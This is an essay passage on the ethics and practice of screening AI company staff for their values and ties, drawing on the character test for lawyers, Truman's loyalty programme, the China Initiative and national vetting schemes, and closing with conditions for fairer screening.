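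Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) uses nationality to decide whom to screen. Many foreign postgraduates and researchers need an ATAS certificate before they can work on subjects with possible military uses, including AI. They give details of their research, previous study, publications and funding, and the Foreign Office decides whether the knowledge might help a weapons programme abroad. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt. If a Chinese student and an American student joined the same laboratory, the government would therefore screen only the Chinese student.

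China is more worried about AI talent leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that the US government might detain them. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. In March, The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had handed their passports to its parent company. These accounts rely largely on unnamed sources, and China does not appear to have published a general rule.

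Travel limits address the danger that a researcher will leave and take her know-how with her, which American companies can do little to prevent. California, for example, will not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. But travel limits also punish people who have done nothing wrong and make it harder for them to work with scientists abroad.

| Measure | Who faces it | What decides the outcome | Any test of values? |
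|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June 2026 | All foreign persons | Nationality and immigration status | No |
| Deemed-export rule | Foreign persons who would receive controlled technology | Nationality and type of technology, then a check of the person's background if a licence is needed | No |
| Graduated vetting, as Khawam and Schnabel propose it | Foreign employees, by level of access | Mostly ties and conduct; sometimes nationality | Hardly any |
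| Government-style checks, as Gekker and colleagues propose them | Staff with sensitive access | Record, finances, ties and openness to pressure | Mostly loyalty to the country |
| EU code | Staff and contractors with access to unreleased weights | Not specified; usually identity and record | No |
| ATAS | Researchers from non-exempt countries | Research subject, past work and ties | No |
| China's reported travel limits | Leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs | What the person knows | No |

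The clearance guidelines come closest to assessing values, because they include allegiance to the United States. But someone can be loyal to his country and still be willing to help his chief executive or president misuse a powerful model, and none of the measures in the table would reliably identify him. US law allows a company to ask him about this in an interview, though he may not answer honestly.

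## The ethics of selecting researchers for their values

Neither the law nor a more accurate test would settle whether a company should turn people away because of their values.

### What a company owes an applicant

The case for selection rests on the difference between refusing someone a job and punishing them. A court needs strong proof before it imprisons anyone, because people have a right to liberty. A school that doubts a caretaker's references can hire someone else without proving that he is dangerous. Similarly, nobody has a right to a post from which they could copy a frontier model or build a secret loyalty into it. If someone misused that post, much of the harm would fall on the public, who never agreed to the risk and cannot check the staff themselves. It seems reasonable for somebody to check on their behalf, even if that means rejecting some harmless people.

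This argument is strong for the few jobs with that kind of access, as long as rejected applicants can find similar work elsewhere. But only a few companies train frontier models. If they all used the same screening firm or shared their results, one false alarm could end an engineer's career in the field. Being rejected would then harm her as much as many punishments do, and she would have a claim to some of the protections that people normally get before they are punished.

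Supporters of selection can also point out that other trusted professions examine applicants' character. American lawyers are a useful comparison because researchers have checked what happened to those who passed.

### The character test for lawyers

Every US state requires would-be lawyers to pass a "character and fitness" inquiry as well as a test of their legal knowledge. *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) describes the process. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire and hand over criminal, credit and driving records. They have to prove their own good character, although the criteria are unclear. When examiners refuse someone, it is often for hiding past misconduct rather than for the misconduct itself. Very few applicants fail. Connecticut turned away one or two people a year, about 0.14% of applicants, and rates in several other states ranged from 0.18% to 1%.

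Levin and two collaborators studied 1,343 people who became lawyers in Connecticut between 1989 and 1992. By 2009 the authorities had disciplined about 2.4% of all the lawyers admitted in those years, and the sample included nearly all of those disciplined. A statistical model based on what the examiners had known about each applicant identified only two of the 145 disciplined lawyers in the sample, and it did not wrongly flag anyone else.

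That result slightly understates how useful the information was, because the model flagged only people whose estimated chance of discipline was above 50%, which hardly anyone reaches when discipline is so rare. For example, 23.8% of the disciplined lawyers had reported overdue credit accounts, compared with 7.2% of the others. But on those figures, a rule against such applicants would have excluded about 12 people who were not disciplined for each one who was, and it would have admitted three-quarters of the lawyers who were later disciplined. Debt may also be a poor measure of honesty. Levin suggests that poorer applicants are more likely to end up working alone or in small firms, whose lawyers receive over 90% of all discipline.

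The legal scholar Deborah Rhode argued in the 1980s that the character inquiry for bar applicants comes "both too early and too late". It comes before applicants have faced the pressures of practice, but after they have spent years and a lot of money on training, which makes examiners reluctant to refuse them. In Connecticut, an average of 10.7 years passed between a lawyer's admission and the complaint that led to discipline. This is another reason for an AI company to check people again before giving them sensitive access, when it can refuse the access and still offer them a different job.

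The inquiry has had at least one apparent success. In 1998 an Illinois committee refused Matthew Hale, a white supremacist, largely because he had dedicated himself to inciting racial hatred. A court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for asking an FBI informant to kill a federal judge. Levin points out that nobody can know whether Hale would have taken a different path as a lawyer. Hale also didn't need a law licence to commit the crime. Someone who wants to steal unreleased model weights does need access to them, so a refusal could achieve more at an AI company than it did in Illinois.

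### Judging people by their traits

Selecting for values can penalise people for what they are like rather than what they have done. An engineer may score high for callousness and still have kept every promise he made to an employer. A company can reply that it is taking a precaution, not accusing him of anything. That reply is fair if the company gives him other work, but not if it lets the score affect his next promotion or shares it with another employer.

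Monitoring people more closely can also produce evidence that seems to justify the monitoring. Florida admits some lawyers with a history of addiction or mental illness on condition that they accept monitoring. It later disciplined ten of the 44 people it admitted this way in 1998 and 1999, a far higher rate than in Connecticut. But Levin notes that the monitoring may have made misconduct easier to detect, and that some of these lawyers got into trouble for missing a drug test that most lawyers don't have to take. An AI company that watched people with worrying scores more closely would probably also catch them breaking more rules.

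Selecting researchers by their past conduct is fairer than selecting them by their traits, and sometimes works better. Levin cites a study in which Maxine Papadakis and colleagues compared 235 doctors whom medical boards had disciplined with a control group. The disciplined doctors were much more likely to have behaved unprofessionally at medical school, according to their supervisors' written comments. Even so, most trainees with poor ratings never face discipline. In a later study, Papadakis and colleagues called unprofessional behaviour during hospital training only "a weak signal".

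### Conscience, privacy and stigma

A company that asks about convictions or mental health is asking for information people normally keep private. Some people change their behaviour long before anyone asks them such questions, so it is not enough that candidates agree to answer and could apply for a less sensitive job. Many states ask aspiring lawyers about their mental health, and Ambrose, Holland-Stergar and Engstrom (2024), in *Mental Health Screening in Lawyer Licensing*, call this a major disincentive to seeking help. A student who hopes to work on frontier models could avoid seeing a psychiatrist for the same reason.

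Such questions also work badly because they depend on honest answers. Only about 2% of the lawyers in the Connecticut sample had reported a psychological diagnosis or treatment. In a 1993 survey, 26% of first-year students at the University of Connecticut's law school said they had received a diagnosis or regular treatment at some point. The two groups answered different questions, but the gap suggests that many applicants did not disclose their history. None of the lawyers who reported treatment was later severely disciplined. Asking a candidate what she would do with access to the weights is easier to defend, because it doesn't require her to disclose her medical history or her religion.

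Screening could also stigmatize people with personality disorders. Most of them will never sabotage anything, and a test that links their diagnosis to catastrophe could make their lives harder. *What is malevolence?* replies that people do not choose their dark traits and often dislike them, and that one can feel compassion for someone while firmly keeping them out of power. It also suggests that dark traits would be easier to notice and discuss if people stopped treating them as proof that someone is irredeemable.

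This attitude is good in a manager but would be hard to maintain in an office. If a company gives everyone on a team the same test and two of them lose their access the next day, their colleagues will draw conclusions whatever the manager says. The label is also less precise than it sounds. *What is malevolence?* stresses that dark traits lie on a continuum and that categories such as "psychopath" depend on fairly arbitrary cut-offs, so the company would treat two nearly identical people very differently.

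### Who decides which values are good

The history of the lawyers' test supports a more political objection. States tightened their standards as the sons of immigrants tried to enter the profession. Later, examiners refused some applicants for suspected communist ties or for objecting to military service, and questioned others at length about being gay or living with a partner outside marriage. The examiners may well have believed they were protecting the public.

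Supporters of screening can reply that companies already judge values informally, and that a written standard would limit how far managers can act on their prejudices. The standard could cover only acts that people of almost any politics reject, such as selling weights to a criminal gang or helping someone overthrow an elected government. The reply seems right for acts like these, but it fails when people disagree about what is harmful. Some researchers think that publishing a model's weights is a public service, and others think it is reckless. If executives decide which view counts as dangerous, they can exclude their critics and call it a safety measure.

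### The federal loyalty programme

The US government ran a much larger test of this kind after the Second World War. In March 1947 President Truman signed *Executive Order 9835*, which called it vitally important that federal employees be of "complete and unswerving loyalty to the United States". The fear behind it had a real basis, since Klaus Fuchs and others had given atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

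During Truman's part of the programme, officials ran 4.76 million background checks in five and a half years, which led to 26,236 FBI investigations, according to an article by the journalist Clay Risen on the website Portside. The government dismissed 560 people, about one for every 8,500 checks. Another 6,828, about 12 times as many, resigned or withdrew their applications without a finding against them. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* quotes a higher estimate of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations for the whole period from 1947 to 1956.

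Risen writes that the programme never discovered a spy, and Kopp (2020), in the Foreign Service Journal, says the same of the loyalty investigations as a whole. Defenders argued that the programme deterred subversives from applying, which may be true and cannot be disproved. Risen answers that it probably also deterred talented people, especially those who had dabbled in left-wing politics as students.

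The programme removed many people who were neither spies nor communists. According to the American Historical Association's *The Social Origins of the Second Red Scare in the United States*, they included liberals, gay employees and leftists who opposed communism or had nothing to do with it. The Week's *Removing ‘the enemy within’* reports that most of the State Department's China experts lost their jobs after the communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949. The experts had warned for years that a communist victory was likely, and their accusers treated the accurate forecast as a sign of sympathy.

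The standard also kept changing. *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that from 1951 a "reasonable doubt" about someone's loyalty was enough to fail them, which in effect made employees prove their innocence. In 1953 President Eisenhower, who had complained that the old programme was too relaxed about gay people and alcoholics, replaced loyalty with security as the main concern. Someone could therefore have passed in 1948 and failed in 1953 on the same facts.

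Some of the harm fell on people nobody had accused. In *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought*, the psychologists Jahoda and Cook (1952) studied how security measures affected federal employees. They concentrated on people about whom routine checks had found nothing bad, as *Morale in the Federal Civil Service* explains. Jahoda said in an interview, *Security and civil rights*, that the measures had seriously affected these employees too, and she believed that this must eventually lower the quality of government work. Her evidence came from intensive interviews and does not support exact figures.

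### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It shows what can happen to a scientific workforce when the authorities treat ties to one country as suspicious. It is not a direct model for what an AI company might do, because the department prosecuted people rather than screening them and did not test their values.

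Under the US Justice Department's China Initiative, prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Several cases failed, including one against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, saw little evidence that the crimes the initiative uncovered justified the expense and distress.

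Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States between December 2021 and March 2022. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford summary of the paper, gives the main results:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had them) | 45% |
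| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |

Of the 445 people who planned to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form, so the government was deterring people who mostly wanted to help it.

The percentages may be too high. The respondents were not a random sample, and the preprint, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), warns that people with strong fears may have been more willing to answer. Two of the researchers also chaired the data committee of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns on the issue. The initiative was not the only cause of fear, since 65% of respondents cited anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe. The paper also found that departures of Chinese-descent scientists rose by 75% after 2018, but they were already rising before then, partly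 because Chinese universities were offering more.

Publication records, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to answer. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used them to study a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which began investigating undisclosed foreign funding in 2018. They compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group's output of papers in the main medical database fell by about 2% relative to the second group's, and citations of their work fell by about 10%. The effect was larger for Asian scientists.

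The disclosed investigations involved only 214 scientists, so the effects on nearly all of the 35,140 must have been indirect. In interviews, scientists said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese colleagues. The pandemic could explain part of the drop, although the drop began in 2019. According to *Pandora's Box*, the NIH's director later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers.

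A company that quietly checks a few dozen people will not frighten a whole field. Screening is more likely to cause fear if staff can't tell what the company is looking for, because then everyone with a relative abroad or an unpopular opinion has to guess whether they are next.

### Three tests that people confuse

"Values screening" can mean testing whether someone would cause serious harm, whether they agree with the company's mission, or whether they are loyal to a government or political cause. The same person can pass one of these tests and fail another.

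Suppose an engineer applies for a job in post-training. She is honest and careful, but thinks the company is releasing models too quickly, and says so in the interview. At her last employer she lost an argument about a product launch, put her objections in writing and then helped make the product safer. She once reported a serious mistake of her own that nobody else had noticed.

A second applicant admires the chief executive and agrees with all the company's plans. He would also train a model to favour the chief executive if asked, because he thinks the right person would be in charge.

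| Test | What it asks | The critic | The admirer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to cause harm | Would this person misuse access, or help someone else do so? | Passes | Fails, if he answers honestly |
| Agreement with the mission | Does this person share the company's aims and strategy? | Fails | Passes |
| Political loyalty | Does this person support the government or its cause? | Depends on who governs | Depends on who governs |

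The critic's disagreement gives her a possible reason to leak or sabotage something, so an interviewer may fairly ask what she would do if she lost another argument. But her record is better evidence of what she would do than her opinions are. Someone who has objected openly and then worked carefully is probably a smaller risk than someone who has never had to choose between an employer and their conscience.

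An AI company may prefer to hire someone who believes in its strategy, as a political campaign would, and there is nothing sinister about that. But it would be wrong to record a candidate as a security risk because she doesn't share that belief. That would be unfair to her, and the company would think it had made itself safer when it had only made its staff more alike.

The political test is the least stable of the three. One administration might see a researcher who signed a letter against military uses of AI as disloyal, and the next might offer her a job, though she had not changed. Oppenheimer lost his clearance partly because officials treated his political views as a sign of disloyalty. A company that combined all three tests into a single "values" score could reject the critic and hire a more dangerous admirer.

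### Conditions for fairer screening

Screening is easier to defend when its depth matches the access a person would have. Levin asks whether it would be fair to exclude an applicant who had a 50% chance of later facing discipline. Perhaps it would not be fair to exclude a lawyer who might neglect a few clients. A much lower chance would be enough to exclude someone who could copy a frontier model, because the harm could be much greater. Screening is also easier to defend when the person loses less. A company can reasonably move an engineer to other work on evidence that would not justify dismissing her.

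Where it can, the company should judge applicants by their conduct, specifically conduct similar to the harm it wants to prevent. Criminal and credit records count as conduct, but Levin points out that they disadvantage poorer applicants and ethnic minorities. A history of mishandling confidential data is more relevant to whether someone can be trusted with model weights than an unpaid bill is.

People should also be given reasons and a chance to appeal. Some errors are easy to correct once the person hears about them, such as the 44 cases of mistaken identity mentioned in Time's *Some Were Disloyal*, an early progress report on the loyalty programme. In these cases, the accused shared a name with a suspect. The 1947 order gave employees who faced charges a hearing, but investigators could withhold informants' names, so employees often had to answer accusations without knowing who had made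 them. Handler (2026), in *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*, argues that the programme unexpectedly led to wider procedural rights for government workers, through internal reforms and court decisions. An AI company could adopt such protections before its screening harms anyone.

If the evidence is too sensitive to share, the appeal should go to an independent reviewer who can see it and overturn the decision. The reviewer should also look for patterns across decisions. If people who have criticised the company's leaders fail three times as often as everyone else, the test may be flawed even if each decision looks reasonable.

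However, good procedure does not make a bad criterion acceptable. A careful and fair hearing on whether an engineer is devoted enough to the chief executive would still be a loyalty test.

The rules should also apply to executives, who should face deeper checks than most engineers and should not choose their own examiner. A board that no founder controls could make these checks a condition of appointment or of continued access to the most sensitive systems.
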